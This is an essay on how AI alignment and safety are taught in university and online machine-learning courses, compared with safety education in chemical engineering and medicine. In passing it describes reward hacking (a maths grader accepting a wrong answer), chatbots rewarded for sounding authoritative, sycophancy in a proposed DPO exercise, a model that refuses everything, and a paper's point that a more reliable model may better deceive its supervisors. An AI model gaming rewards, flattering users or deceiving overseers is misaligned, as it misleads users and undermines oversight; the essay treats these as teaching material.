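Many courses teach RLHF together with training for capability. *Post-training*, a Boston University lecture (Mueller and Gao, 2026), lists RLHF, DPO and RLVR as common post-training methods and says post-training "aligns" a model to be more helpful or better at following instructions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Welleck, 2025) illustrates one training loop with two tasks, adding 2 and 3 correctly and answering "How are you?" politely. This is sensible for teaching the algorithm, but *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards (RLVR)*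 (Zhang) separates the methods by purpose, with RLHF for alignment (helpfulness and safety) and RLVR for reasoning.

A checkable reward can also be wrong. Stanford's optional *CS336 Assignment 5 Supplement (alignment)* (2025) has students mark a model's answers to school maths problems using only the last number in each output. For a problem whose answer is 72 clips, the response "She sold 15 clips, not 72" would get full marks. In the assignment this would only distort a test score, but a developer who used the same rule as a reward would train the model to exploit it. Notes on a guest lecture in Stanford's deep reinforcement learning course, *Post-Training, RLHF, and DPO*, point out that checkable rewards also cannot cover tone, judgement or much of safety.

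### Four questions about a lecture

Lecture titles such as "Alignment" or "Post-training" are a poor guide to whether students learn anything about safety. A department can find out more by asking four questions.

1. What purpose does the instructor give for the method?
2. Which failures does the instructor name? The main ones are sycophancy, over-optimisation and unrepresentative raters.
3. What does the graded work measure?
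4. Does any reading or slide doubt that the method is enough?

The third question deserves the most weight because students spend far longer on an assignment than on a slide. Raters belong in the second question because a reward model learns the opinions of particular people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and according to Berkeley's slides, the resulting alignment reflects their values and judgements.

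The table applies the questions to four courses taught in spring or winter 2026.

| Course | Purpose | Failures named | Required work | Doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford CS224N | Satisfying human preferences | Reward hacking, over-optimisation, biased raters | Not stated in the slides | Yes, on a closing slide |
| Stanford CS336 | Reasoning, in the assignment | Over-optimisation and overconfidence, in the 2025 lectures | Solving maths problems | None on the schedule |
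| Carnegie Mellon 11-711 | An application of reinforcement learning | Not stated on the schedule | Building a language model and a larger system, then a project | None among the listed readings |
| Berkeley CS288 | Making the model usable | Reward hacking, a bias towards long answers, a narrow group of raters | Not stated in the slides | Partly, through research on flawed preferences |

CS224N is strongest on RLHF's failures. Yang tells students that human preferences are unreliable and that models of those preferences are even more so. The slides cite the CoastRunners boat and explain that chatbots earn rewards for sounding authoritative and helpful, whether or not they are right. This comes close to describing sycophancy, although the slides don't use the word. The slides also cover raters' low wages and biases. Yang writes that RLHF may not be able to solve some limitations of large models,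 including their tendency to make things up. However, Yang's plan gives only 5 minutes to the limits of reinforcement learning and reward models and 5 to preference data, compared with 25 for DPO.

UC Berkeley's lecture states a more practical purpose but names similar failures. It also reports mixed results for InstructGPT. People preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training made answers more truthful but did not reduce bias on the tests OpenAI used, and it made the model worse at some standard tasks. The slides credit Princeton's COS 484, so some of this framing probably reaches Princeton students too.

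Carnegie Mellon University's *Advanced Natural Language Processing* (2026) covers RLHF in a unit on reinforcement learning and agents. The two main readings for the class are the InstructGPT paper and the paper on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained largely on checkable answers. The InstructGPT paper discusses whose preferences the model learns, so a student who reads it closely will encounter part of the alignment problem.

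Many students also read the standard language processing textbook. Its chapter *Post-training* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) is subtitled "Instruction Tuning, Alignment, and Test-Time Compute" in the August 2025 draft. The chapter opens with an Arthur C. Clarke quotation about control, in which an astronaut threatens to disconnect a disobedient computer, but the first problem it raises, models that fail to follow instructions, is about usefulness. According to the release notes, the current edition of the textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), also includes about half of a new chapter on interpretability.

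An instructor who assigns the chapter still has to decide what students do with it. The University of Washington's *NLP and LMs* (2026) assigns it for a class called "Posttraining; Alignment" on 6 May. The course lists no reading for a class two weeks later on evaluation and the safety of language models.

### What CS336 requires

CS336 is Stanford's course on building a language model from scratch. It is more specialised than the other courses, but its assignments matter because other universities reuse them. The fifth and last assignment has "alignment" in its title, and its content has changed substantially.

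In 2024, Stanford had students annotate data for instruction tuning and then "implement and apply RLHF to align the model". The next year's handout, *CS336 Assignment 5 (alignment)* (2025), required students to train a small model on competition maths, first on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, then on the model's own correct attempts, and finally with GRPO. Aligning a model to human preferences became "entirely optional". The 2026 schedule again requires students to train models to reason about maths problems, and it puts "safety alignment methods such as DPO" in "Optional Part 2".

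A student can therefore complete the alignment assignment without training a model on anyone's preferences or testing whether it is safe. The lecture titles are also a poor guide to what the course teaches about alignment. The only 2026 lecture with "alignment" in its title is on multimodality, meaning models that handle images or sound as well as text.

The required work has some value for safety. In 2025, students had to read at least ten outputs that received no credit for format and at least ten with the right format but a wrong answer. For each group, they decided whether the model or the grading program was at fault, much as an engineer looking for a faulty reward would. But a model that games its reward produces answers the program accepts, and the question covers only rejected ones. It would take very little time to add ten accepted answers and ask whether the reasoning in each is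 sound.

The lectures also cover some failures. *CS336 Lecture 15*, a published set of notes on the 2025 course, describes how hard it is to get good judgements from raters and how detailed training examples can teach a model to invent citations. The notes on the next class, *CS336 Lecture 16*, cover over-optimisation and the overconfidence of models after reinforcement learning.

New York University has adapted the assignment, with permission, as *Building LLM Reasoners Assignment 3* (2026). The NYU version's title is just "Reasoning RL", which describes the work more accurately.

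### Has alignment become mainstream?

An optimist could say that alignment has moved from a small research community into ordinary courses, where students now implement alignment methods. Safety courses teach the same methods. UC San Diego's, for example, presents RLHF, DPO and supervised fine-tuning as popular ways to align a model, and notes that they also improve reasoning and instruction-following. Students who know how a reward model works are better prepared to understand why it fails.

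The opposite view is that "alignment" has come to mean making models useful. Northeastern University's 2024 lecture notes, *Post Training or Aligning LLMs*, say that post-training is about "making models useful or if you're fancy alignment". RLHF Book's *Overview*, the opening lecture of the researcher Nathan Lambert's online course, credits RLHF with better formatting and style and a better product.

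In *Position*, a paper for a major machine learning conference, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) help explain how the two views arose. They distinguish three meanings of "AI alignment": a system reliably does its tasks, it doesn't worsen social problems, or it doesn't pursue goals that could lead it to take control from people. They trace the phrase to research on the third, around 2016, and put InstructGPT's use of the word under the first. They also argue that these aims can conflict. For example, a model that makes fewer factual mistakes is more reliable but may also be better at deceiving the people who supervise it. They offer this as a question for experiments and present no measurements, so instructors should teach it as a hypothesis.

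The optimistic view depends on students implementing alignment, and the evidence that they do is weak. CS336 students can skip preference training, and none of the assignments on Carnegie Mellon's list requires it. The pessimistic view goes too far if it implies that instruction-following has nothing to do with alignment. A model that ignores a request isn't doing what its user intends, so correcting it is part of alignment, though an easy part. The harm comes when students conclude that RLHF has dealt with the rest. In BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment*, a course from a non-profit that trains people for safety work, RLHF takes up one of 12 units. The next units cover supervising systems that are hard for people to check, keeping control of them, and studying how they work internally.

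In an audit, the label "technique only" fits an assignment that trains a model on maths and measures only accuracy. A lecture that names failures counts as safety content, but a department should record separately whether students have to find a failure themselves.

Instructors can improve the lecture without replacing it. *Post-training (cont'd)* (Vu, 2026) reviews the alignment pipeline and then covers emergent misalignment, so students see that narrow fine-tuning can undo good behaviour elsewhere. Changes to widely used slides would reach more courses. *The Post-Training Frontier* (Sharma, 2026), a lecture for another Stanford course, is based on CS224N's slides, and *Fine-tuning and Alignment* (Heintz, 2026), from Linköping University in Sweden, uses one of the same slide headings.

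### One model, two measurements

Two assignments come close to measuring helpfulness and safety together. In Stanford's optional supplement, students score the same model on general knowledge, maths, the quality of its answers and its responses to dangerous requests, then try to get it to help with three malicious tasks. Instruction tuning alone takes about 24 hours on an H100, an expensive processor, which may be one reason the supplement is optional. *CSE 5525 (Spring 2026) Default Final Project* (2026) uses a model with about a billion parameters and has students analyse where alignment helps and hurts.

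Measuring helpfulness and safety on the same model matters because either score is easy to raise alone. A model that refuses every request gets a perfect safety score on a test of dangerous requests, even though it is useless.

A smaller assignment could focus on sycophancy. Groups of three students receive a model of about a billion parameters that has already been through instruction tuning, along with 3,000 comparisons. In 1,000 of these, the user states a false belief, and the instructor has arranged for the response that agrees with the user to win 73 per cent of the time. Students train the model with DPO at β = 0.5 and β = 0.1, then make three measurements on questions that were not in the training data:

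- helpfulness: how often a judge prefers the trained model's answers to the starting model's on 200 ordinary requests, with students checking 20 of the judgements by hand
- sycophancy: how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user insists on a wrong one, on 200 questions
- openness to correction: how often it accepts a right answer from the user after getting the question wrong, on another 200

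The third measurement is there because a model that never changed its mind would do perfectly on the second. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Helpfulness | Sycophancy | Openness to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 60% | 48% | 94% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 63% | 88% | 98% |
| DPO, β = 0.1, repaired data | 61% | 10% | 88% |

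A student who looked only at helpfulness would choose the third model, but the difference between 60 and 63 per cent could easily be chance, because with 200 requests each of these percentages has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The rise in sycophancy from 48 to 88 per cent is too large to put down to chance. Students should also compare their results with the formula, which predicts 65 per cent at β = 0.5 for a model that starts at 20. They may well get a lower figure, because training stopped early or because the sycophancy did not fully carry over to new questions.

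For the last model, students change the comparisons so that the correct answer wins, then train again. The ten marks could be split into three for the training and measurements, three for explaining which comparisons caused the failure, two for the repair, and two for describing a harm that none of the three measurements would detect. A good answer to the last part might be that the model still helps users who ask for something dangerous, which no question tested.

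The computing cost should be manageable. In March 2026, one of the cloud services that Stanford recommends charged $6.25 an hour for a B200, a newer processor than the H100, and gave each user $30 of free computing a month. A group that needs two hours would use $12.50 of this allowance. To make room in a course like CS336, the instructor could make one of the maths training methods optional and require this instead.

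## Online deep learning courses

Many people who build AI systems learned to do so through online courses rather than at a university. The author of an online course can change what every later learner sees by editing one page, whereas making the same change across universities would require hundreds of departments to agree.

Providers report large but imprecise student numbers. DeepLearning.AI, Andrew Ng's teaching company, said in 2022 that 4.8 million people had taken his first machine learning course since 2012. Google said in 2024 that millions had used its Machine Learning Crash Course since 2018. fast.ai, a small teaching and research group founded by Jeremy Howard and Rachel Thomas, used the website for its 2020 course, *Deep Learning for Coders with fastai and PyTorch*, to claim "hundreds of thousands" of students. Its announcement of the next version, *A new edition* (2022), repeated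 the phrase and added that people had viewed the videos over 6 million times. The course's home page, *Practical Deep Learning*, still gave both figures in July 2026, so they are at least four years old.

These totals measure how many people started a course or how many times a video was played, not how many people finished. Even so, if 200,000 people started fast.ai's course and one in 20 watched its ethics lesson, the lesson would have reached 10,000 people, slightly more than Harvard's embedded ethics programme had reached by spring 2023.

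### What the main courses include

Online courses change without notice, so the table gives the edition each row describes. Lengths are approximate.

| Course | Lesson | Length and place | Graded? | Safety, or only fairness and privacy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast.ai, Practical Deep Learning for Coders (2022) | Data ethics | 2 hours 7 minutes, as a bonus after lesson 8 | No | Mostly ethics, with some safety |
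| Ng, Machine Learning Specialization (2022) | Fairness and ethics; ethics of recommender systems | Two 10-minute videos, in the second and third of three courses | No programming assignment | Fairness in the first, a badly chosen objective in the second |
| Ng, Deep Learning Specialization (2021 update) | Removing bias from word vectors | One 10-minute video, in the last of five courses | Exercise optional and ungraded | Fairness only |
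| Google, Machine Learning Crash Course (2024) | Fairness | 1 hour 50 minutes, as the last module | Quiz for a badge | Fairness only |
| MIT 6.S191 (2024 and 2025) | Limits of deep learning; a lab on face detection | One-hour lecture after the main techniques; second of three labs | Not for online learners | Safety in the lecture, fairness in the lab |
| Hugging Face, LLM Course (2025) | Bias and limitations | One short page near the end of the first chapter | Not separately | Fairness only |

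Most of these lessons come at or near the end of a course or part of one, and no course requires a graded assignment explicitly about safety. MIT's lecture is the closest to a safety lesson because it covers adversarial examples and how models behave on unfamiliar data.

Ng's Deep Learning Specialization also has a good lesson on wrong objectives that a search for "ethics" or "safety" would miss. It is in the third course, in the material on choosing metrics. In the example, an app shows users pictures of cats. Classifier A has an error rate of 3 per cent but lets some pornographic images through, while classifier B has an error rate of 5 per cent and lets none through. A scores better on the metric, but the company and its users prefer B. Ng fixes this by giving pornographic images more weight in the error. Suppose each classifier is tested on 1,000 images and five of A's 30 mistakes are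 pornographic. With a weight of 10, A's mistakes count as 25 + 5 × 10 = 75 and B's still count as 50, so B now scores better.

That course has graded quizzes on choosing metrics and on training data that differ from the data the model will be used on. A learner who only wants the certificate therefore has to think about a misleading metric but can skip the exercise on biased word vectors.

*Lecture 9*, the last lecture of Full Stack Deep Learning's 2022 online course, uses overfitting, which every learner has seen, to introduce the same problem. Training loss is a proxy for performance on new data. At first both improve, but if training goes on too long, the loss keeps falling while performance on new data gets worse. The lecture then applies the idea to proxies for what people care about. Overfitting is probably a better starting point for programmers than a news story, because they can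 reproduce it in any notebook they already have.

### How fast.ai added ethics

fast.ai's course is for people with a year of coding experience and no university mathematics. Ethics was in it early, though not prominently. A learner's notes on a class of 28 November 2018, *Lesson 6*, list "Ethics and Data Science" as the last topic, after dropout, convolutional networks, data cleaning and several others.

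Thomas, a mathematician and former software engineer, then gave the subject much more attention. In August 2019 she became director of a new data ethics centre at the University of San Francisco. The university also made a data ethics course compulsory for its data science master's students, according to *USF Launches New Center of Applied Data Ethics* (Thomas, 2019). fast.ai can't require anyone to take a course, so she made data ethics a full lesson in its 2020 deep learning course, the fifth of eight. Thomas also co-wrote "Data Ethics", the third chapter of the accompanying book, Howard and Gugger's *Deep Learning for Coders with fastai and PyTorch* (2020).

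A draft of that chapter, *Data Ethics* (Thomas, 2020), explains that it belongs in a book about coding because data scientists make decisions nobody else can easily inspect. This applies even to those who say they are not politicians and are just trying to build the most predictive model they can. They choose the loss function, the validation data and what the model does with inputs unlike those it was trained on. The judges, doctors and product managers who use the system later are badly placed to understand those choices, let alone change them. For example, when researchers found that Amazon's face recognition made racially biased errors, Amazon said the researchers should have changed the default settings, but it had not told police departments to change them either.

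The draft adds that engineers can be punished personally. The first person to go to prison over Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests was an engineer who had followed orders.

The argument about hidden decisions is the stronger of the two, and it applies just as well to safety. But it is a better argument for discussing safety throughout a course than for adding a separate lesson. If the choice of loss function is an ethical decision, the best time to discuss it is when the learner chooses one. The draft is partly consistent with this, since it says the chapter is not the only place in the book that deals with ethics.

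### How much of the lesson is safety

Thomas's *Ethics for Data Science* is a transcript of the 2020 lesson, which lasts just over two hours. Most of it concerns bias, disinformation, errors in official databases, diversity and regulation. When a viewer asked whether AI ethics was a first-world problem, Thomas said that she was interested in how technology harms people now and that questions about computers becoming sentient were not her focus.

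About 13 minutes of the lesson, a tenth of the total, cover metrics and what goes wrong when people or machines pursue them. Thomas describes how some English hospitals responded to government targets for emergency department waiting times by cancelling operations to free staff and keeping patients in ambulances, where the wait didn't count. She also describes essay-grading software that gave high marks to gibberish with sophisticated words. The same software marked African American students lower than expert human graders did, so this example covers both specification gaming and fairness. Her third case is YouTube, whose engineers used watch time as a proxy for viewers' happiness and ended up rewarding videos that told people the rest of the media was lying.

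An audit that recorded this lesson only as "ethics" would therefore miss a useful introduction to wrong objectives. The lesson also covers oversight, because Thomas insists that every system needs a way to find and correct its mistakes. In Arkansas, a programming error cut the home care of people with cerebral palsy, and they had no way to appeal. The lesson gives learners nothing to do, however. The book's chapter ends with review questions, such as where most of the images in a well-known photograph collection come from, but learners can answer these without training a model or finding a fault in one.

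### From fifth lesson to bonus

In August 2020, fast.ai released a separate ethics course with six lessons and no prerequisites. *Applied Data Ethics, a new free course, is essential for all working* (Thomas, 2020) describes the course as covering subjects from disinformation to "algorithmic colonialism". A year later, Thomas recut the deep learning lesson into short videos, mostly 6 to 13 minutes long, which she expected to be easier to watch, share or skip around (*11 Short Videos About AI Ethics*, 2021).

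Howard taught the next edition live in Brisbane from April to June 2022. The University of Queensland advertised a data ethics lesson by Thomas and listed reflection on ethics among the six learning outcomes, but the course had no formal assessment, only informal quizzes. In July, fast.ai published the edition online, announcing nine lessons but describing only eight, none of them on ethics. The ninth is probably the page now called *Bonus*, which has no new video and reuses Thomas's 2020 recording.

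The stated aims also changed. In 2020, the website's list of what learners would know by the end included how to think about the ethical implications of their work. The current list leaves out that item but keeps the others in much the same words.

The ethics lesson is no shorter and is still free to watch, but a single revision made it an extra for everyone who has started the course since July 2022. fast.ai has not said publicly why it moved the lesson. It may have done so because the old recording fitted awkwardly among new ones, or because learners who wanted more could by then take the separate course. A department can lose a module from its main course in the same way once it offers an elective on the topic.

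### Why placement matters more online

University students may sit through a dull lecture because it is on the timetable and may be on the exam, but online learners have neither reason to stay. Even at Harvard, most of one class skipped an optional ethics session.

When students keep dropping out of a course, a lesson's position strongly affects how many of them see it. Suppose 100 people start a course and 10% of those remaining drop out after each lesson. 66 would reach the fifth lesson, but only 43 would reach a bonus lesson placed after the eighth. If half of those 43 skip it because it is labeled a bonus, about 22 would watch it. A ten-minute exercise inside the second lesson would reach 90.

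Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente reported in 2019 that about 3 per cent of participants in Harvard's and MIT's courses on the online platform edX completed them in 2017–18. Among those who had paid to be eligible for a certificate, 46 per cent finished. The difference doesn't prove that certificates keep people going, since people who pay are more committed from the start.

Philip Guo and Katharina Reinecke found in 2014 that learners who earned certificates in four edX courses had skipped 22 per cent of the material on average. Many learners could therefore earn a certificate without opening a course's ethics lesson, unless some of the marks depend on it.

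Another problem with a two-hour recording is its length. In a 2014 study of edX videos, Guo and colleagues found that the median time people spent watching a video was at most six minutes, regardless of its length. Thomas's short videos suit this viewing pattern better than the full lesson, but fast.ai's bonus page uses the full lesson.

A required exercise would avoid most of these difficulties. By the end of fast.ai's second lesson, learners have built an image classifier and put it online. Before they put it online, the notebook could have them test it on ten photographs from their own phones, including two that belong to none of the categories. A classifier for three kinds of bear will usually label a dog as some kind of bear, often with high confidence. Learners would compare the error rate on these photographs with the rate on the validation set, then write down what the app should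 do when the classifier's confidence is low. The notebook can check the calculation automatically, and other learners could read the written answers on the course forum.

### What viewing figures can show

None of these providers appears to publish completion figures for its ethics lesson, and public view counts are easy to misread as a substitute. *Practical Deep Learning for Coders*, a page that tracks YouTube videos, gives 340,006 views for a copy of fast.ai's 2020 course posted as a single video more than 11 hours long. Class Central's page of the same name lists "Lesson 5 - Data ethics" among its contents. The view count includes people who left during the first lesson or skipped the fifth, so it doesn't show how many saw Thomas's lesson.

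Separate videos are more informative, provided that each lesson is compared with its neighbours. Later lessons nearly always have fewer views than the first, whatever their topic. In a hypothetical playlist where lesson 4 had 100,000 views and lesson 6 had 80,000, we would expect about 90,000 for lesson 5. A count of 50,000 would suggest that many people had skipped lesson 5 and gone on to lesson 6. Anyone can do the same calculation for a real playlist.

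Even a clear gap would be hard to interpret here. Some learners read the chapter or watched the short videos instead. People who never meant to learn deep learning may also have watched only the ethics lesson, and their views would hide some of the skipping. The 2022 edition also reuses the 2020 recording, so the total for that recording could mix viewers who saw it as lesson 5 with viewers who saw it as a bonus.

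Individual learners' notes are even weaker evidence. One set, *Deep Learning for Coders (2020)*, has pages for lessons 1 to 4 and 6 to 8, and the words "Lesson 5 missing". The writer gives no reason, and may have watched the lesson without taking notes.

A provider could settle the question in a few months by randomly assigning new learners to get the same ethics lesson either as the fifth lesson or as a bonus. It could record how many in each group opened the lesson and how many went on to the next technical one, since a compulsory lesson might drive people away. A third group could get the phone exercise instead. At the end, the provider would give all three groups a new model with a misleading metric and ask what was wrong with it. It should also send this test to people who stopped early, because comparing only those who finished would favour a version that made the less interested learners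 quit.

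## Making safety a requirement: chemical engineering and medicine

University departments and online providers don't have to keep a safety lesson, so they can drop it the next time they revise a course. Two older fields have tried to prevent this by making safety a required subject. American chemical engineering degrees have had to cover the hazards of chemical processes since 2012. Medicine has been moving toward a similar requirement since 1999, but more slowly and through several bodies.

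### Teaching materials without a requirement

Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases in chemical plants. The subject gained urgency in 1984, when a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed over 2,000 people within days. The following year, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), the profession's main society, set up a centre for process safety.

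*The 2023 Timepoint in the Development of Process Safety Education* (Ford, Dahm and colleagues, 2025) describes how the subject then reached students. The centre published a book of safety problems for use in ordinary courses, with free copies for students and solutions for teachers. Daniel Crowl and Joseph Louvar wrote the first suitable undergraduate textbook. In 1992, the centre started Safety and Chemical Engineering Education (SAChE). The programme has produced 70 teaching modules and grown from 37 member institutions to over 100. Teachers could also attend workshops with plant tours and talks by industry experts.

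Fourteen years after SAChE began, few departments required a safety course. In a 2006 survey by a process safety centre at Texas A&M University, 21 per cent of the 102 departments that replied had a required course, and 24 per cent had an elective. The survey did not cover safety taught within other courses, so it probably missed much of what SAChE had achieved.

### The explosion at T2 Laboratories

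T2 Laboratories was a 12-person company in Jacksonville, Florida, owned by a chemical engineer and a chemist. It made a petrol additive in a 2,450-gallon reactor. On 19 December 2007, during the 175th batch, the reactor exploded, killing four people, including the chemical engineer, and injuring 32. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot issue fines or regulations. It worked out the cause of the explosion by repeating the recipe in small test cells.

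CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) explains that in the first step, sodium reacted with another ingredient and gave off heat, which the operators removed by boiling water in a jacket around the reactor. They normally ran this step at about 350°F. Above 390°F, the sodium also reacts with the solvent, far more violently. In test cells, this second reaction raised the temperature by up to 2,340°F per minute. The cooling system had no backup, so once it failed, the batch only had to warm by about 40°F for the second reaction to start.

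The chemist had made about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass vessel. By his account, he never went above 380°F, so he never saw the second reaction. His vessel sometimes needed heating, because a small vessel has a lot of wall for its volume and loses heat easily. The full-size reactor held about 9,300 litres. If the two had the same shape, the reactor had about a twenty-first as much wall per litre, since the cube root of 9,300 is about 21. A machine learning student might recognise the change from test vessel to reactor as distribution shift.

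The owners had other warnings. Three of the first ten full-size batches heated up unexpectedly, and each time the owners adjusted the recipe or the procedure and carried on. A consultant told them they needed a hazard and operability study, in which a team goes through a process step by step and asks what would happen if, say, a flow stopped or a temperature rose. CSB found no evidence that they ever did one, and in 2005 they made the batches a third larger.

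CSB concluded that T2 had not recognised the danger of a runaway reaction. T2's chemical engineer had a bachelor's degree in the subject and was active on his university's curriculum advisory board, so the investigators looked at what such degrees taught. They found that most did not specifically address reactive hazards and no accreditation rule required them to. CSB recommended that AIChE and ABET, which accredits engineering as well as computing degrees, make awareness of these hazards a requirement. It also asked AIChE to promote its process safety certificate to students.

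To show how little departments taught about safety, CSB cited the 2006 survey but put the share with a required course at 11 per cent. The lower figure comes from dividing by all 180 departments that received the survey, which counts every department that did not reply as having no course.

Poor education explains only part of the accident. The owners had already seen a runaway reaction in the fifth batch and had ignored advice to do the study that would probably have exposed the danger. A better-taught engineer might have taken both warnings more seriously, but would still have faced a shortage of money at first and growing orders later. The recommendation also covered only chemical engineering degrees, so it would not have reached people like the other owner, the chemist who developed the recipe.

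Degree requirements turned out to be easier to change than federal rules. In 2002, the CSB asked regulators to extend their safety rules to more reactive hazards. They had not fully done so by 2009, and T2's process fell outside the two main sets of rules.

### The new criterion

ABET approved a change to its requirements for chemical engineering degrees in October 2011, according to CSB. The degrees already had to cover applying science to the design, analysis and control of processes, and ABET added "including the hazards associated with these processes", as Harding, Harding and Montagna quote in *What should every graduating chemical engineer know about process safety*. The new requirement first applied in the 2012–13 evaluations, according to *Process Safety in the Classroom*, nearly five years after the explosion.

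These seven words cover every kind of process hazard, which is more than CSB had asked for. They don't specify a course, a number of hours or a method, so a department could meet the requirement with a whole course or with a few sessions in several courses. Because the words are part of a sentence about design and control, teachers of those subjects could also see that teaching hazards was partly their job.

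ABET already expected all engineering students to learn to consider health and safety in their designs, but this general expectation had not led most chemical engineering departments to teach runaway reactions. Computing is in a similar position today. ABET expects computing graduates to make ethical judgements but does not tell departments to teach how a learning system fails.

### What departments did next

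The table combines four surveys reported by Ford and colleagues and Harding and colleagues.

| Survey | Departments answering | Required course | Elective | Safety spread through other courses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 102 | 21% | 24% | Not asked |
| 2012 | 106 | 27% | 23% | Not asked |
| 2014 | 81 | 37% | 9% | About half |
| 2023 | 95 | 44% | Not stated | 68% |

In 2023, 22 per cent of departments both required a course and spread safety through other courses.

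The share of departments with a required course more than doubled, but the new criterion doesn't explain all of the increase. Some of it came before the first evaluations under the criterion, and different departments answered each survey. Departments that care about safety are also more likely to reply, and over half of the people who answered in 2023 taught process safety themselves. But even if none of the departments that didn't reply required a course, the departments that replied would account for about 34 per cent of the 8,697 American chemical engineering graduates of 2022.

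Surveys of individual courses are more mixed, and suggest that departments added safety to some courses while others lost it. The natural place to teach T2's mistake is the course on reaction kinetics, which covers how fast reactions go. In 2010, 25 per cent of departments covered reactivity hazards there, and in 2020, 68 per cent of courses did. But in the first course on material and energy balances, the share covering safety, health and the environment fell from 64 per cent in 2011 to 48 per cent in 2021.

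Researchers outside this series of surveys have been less positive. *Statistical analysis of undergraduate chemical engineering curricula* (2017) describes process safety courses in the United States as scarce. *Analysis of chemical engineering curriculum to improve process safety competency*, which looked at the top 300 universities in a 2019 world ranking, concludes that undergraduate degrees still teach too little process safety.

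Ford and colleagues also found that departments that only spread safety through other courses expected less skill of their students than departments with a single required course, which surprised the researchers. This is a warning for anyone who plans to rely on modules, since a department may have safety in five courses and nobody responsible for what students can do at the end. The evidence is weak, though, because many respondents at departments that only spread the material may not have known what their colleagues expected. Only 12 of the 44 respondents there taught process safety, compared with 19 of 21 at departments with only a required course. The survey also measured teachers' expectations and did not test students.

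Ready-made materials were widely but not universally used. By 2022, SAChE offered 36 online courses. Of the departments surveyed, 37 per cent required none and 34 per cent required one to five. *Analysis of the Use of SAChE Modules in Undergraduate Programs* (2024) found an association between requiring the modules and having higher expectations of students. Departments that take safety seriously would probably do both, so this doesn't show that the modules raised standards.

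Teachers' complaints would be familiar to computing instructors. Of the departments without a required course, 24 said it was hard to fit safety into the curriculum, and one said it was already being asked to cut about 15 credits. Others lacked staff with industrial experience. Crowl, who wrote the textbook and worked on the 2023 survey, says the comments about staffing have not changed since 1990, despite three decades of workshops and free materials.

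ABET's *Proposed Program Criteria for Chemical, Biochemical* (2025) would keep the existing wording on hazards and require anyone teaching the degree's specialised courses to have had training in effective teaching within the past six years. If ABET adopts the proposal this autumn, it will apply from 2027–28. The training would help with teaching in general, but a lecturer could meet the requirement without learning anything about hazards.

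### Patient safety in medicine

Medicine started from an estimate of deaths. In November 1999, the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, published *To Err Is Human*. It estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 patients a year in American hospitals. The higher figure came from a study of hospitals in New York, where treatment had harmed 3.7 per cent of patients, 13.6 per cent of those had died, and about 58 per cent of the harm had been preventable. Applied to the 33.6 million hospital admissions of 1997, this gives

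33,600,000 × 0.037 × 0.136 × 0.58 ≈ 98,000

The calculation assumes that fatal harm was as preventable as other harm, and that New York was typical. It also counts a patient who would have died within days the same as one who would have lived for decades. In a 2001 study, Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer had doctors review deaths at veterans' hospitals. The doctors rated almost a quarter as at least possibly preventable, but estimated that with the best care only about 0.5 per cent of the patients would have lived another three months in good cognitive health. The Institute's estimate nevertheless made patient safety a national issue.

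*To Err Is Human* blamed badly designed systems more than careless individuals. It recommended that professional societies write a curriculum on patient safety and push for it to be included in training and certification. Progress was slow. In a 2006 survey of the people who run internal medicine training at American and Canadian medical schools, only about a quarter reported having an explicit patient safety curriculum.

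The World Health Organization (WHO) published a patient safety curriculum guide for medical schools in 2009 and extended it in 2011 to dentistry, midwifery, nursing and pharmacy. The guide covers 11 topics, including teamwork, learning from errors and safe use of medicines, along with advice for teachers new to the subject. A school can add the topics one at a time to its existing courses, for example by teaching medication errors in pharmacology.

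Accreditors also became involved, mainly in residency, the years of supervised hospital work after medical school. In 1999, the body that accredits American residencies adopted general competencies that included improving care and understanding health systems. In 2012, it began visiting teaching hospitals to examine, among other things, how residents took part in patient safety work. Medical schools lagged behind. In 2010, an expert panel convened by the Lucian Leape Institute judged that they were not teaching safety adequately and wanted accreditors to require it.

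The best-known review of this teaching, by Brian Wong and colleagues in 2010, covered 41 published curricula on patient safety and quality improvement, of which 24 were for residents, 14 for medical students and three for both. Learners generally liked them, and most of the curricula that reported an evaluation had improved learners' knowledge. Thirteen led to changes in how a hospital or clinic delivered care, and seven significantly improved the process of care they had targeted. These are better results than any AI ethics module has shown, but teachers are more likely to publish a course that went well. A better process, such as more patients receiving a recommended test, doesn't guarantee that fewer patients come to harm.

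Matthew Kirkman and colleagues updated this research in 2015 with studies published since 2009. They again found gains in knowledge and attitudes, but little evidence about lasting changes in behaviour or benefits to patients.

A study at the University of Missouri shows how much knowledge and behaviour can differ. Wendy Madigosky and colleagues taught second-year medical students about patient safety and surveyed them again a year later. By then, 76 per cent said they had seen an error. Of those, 71 per cent had told another student and 46 per cent a faculty member, but only 7 per cent had used the official reporting system. A test of whether the students could define a reportable error would not have shown how few of them used that system.

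Wong and colleagues found that courses worked best when enough teachers knew the subject, when it did not compete too much with other material, and when learners were enthusiastic. Some learners noticed that their hospitals did not follow the practices they were being taught. A machine learning student could have the same experience in a first job if the company releases models without the checks the course required.

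### The order of events

The two fields went through similar steps at different times.

| Step | Chemical engineering | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Event that drew attention | Bhopal (1984), then T2 (2007) | Estimate of hospital deaths (1999) |
| Body that named education | CSB (2009) | Institute of Medicine (1999) |
| Ready-made materials | Problem book, textbook, then SAChE (from 1992) | WHO guides (2009 and 2011) |
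| Accreditor | One criterion for all chemical engineering degrees (2011) | Competencies (1999) and hospital visits (2012), for residencies |
| Help for teachers | Workshops run by the profession and industry | Advice in the WHO guides |

Chemical engineering had safety teaching materials almost 20 years before ABET changed its criterion to require the subject, so a department with no specialist could start with a textbook and a set of tested modules. In medicine, the call for a curriculum came ten years before the WHO guide, and schools had to develop much of their early teaching themselves. A requirement without materials would probably have produced many hurried lectures, though two cases can't prove that one order is better.

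### Does the comparison hold for machine learning?

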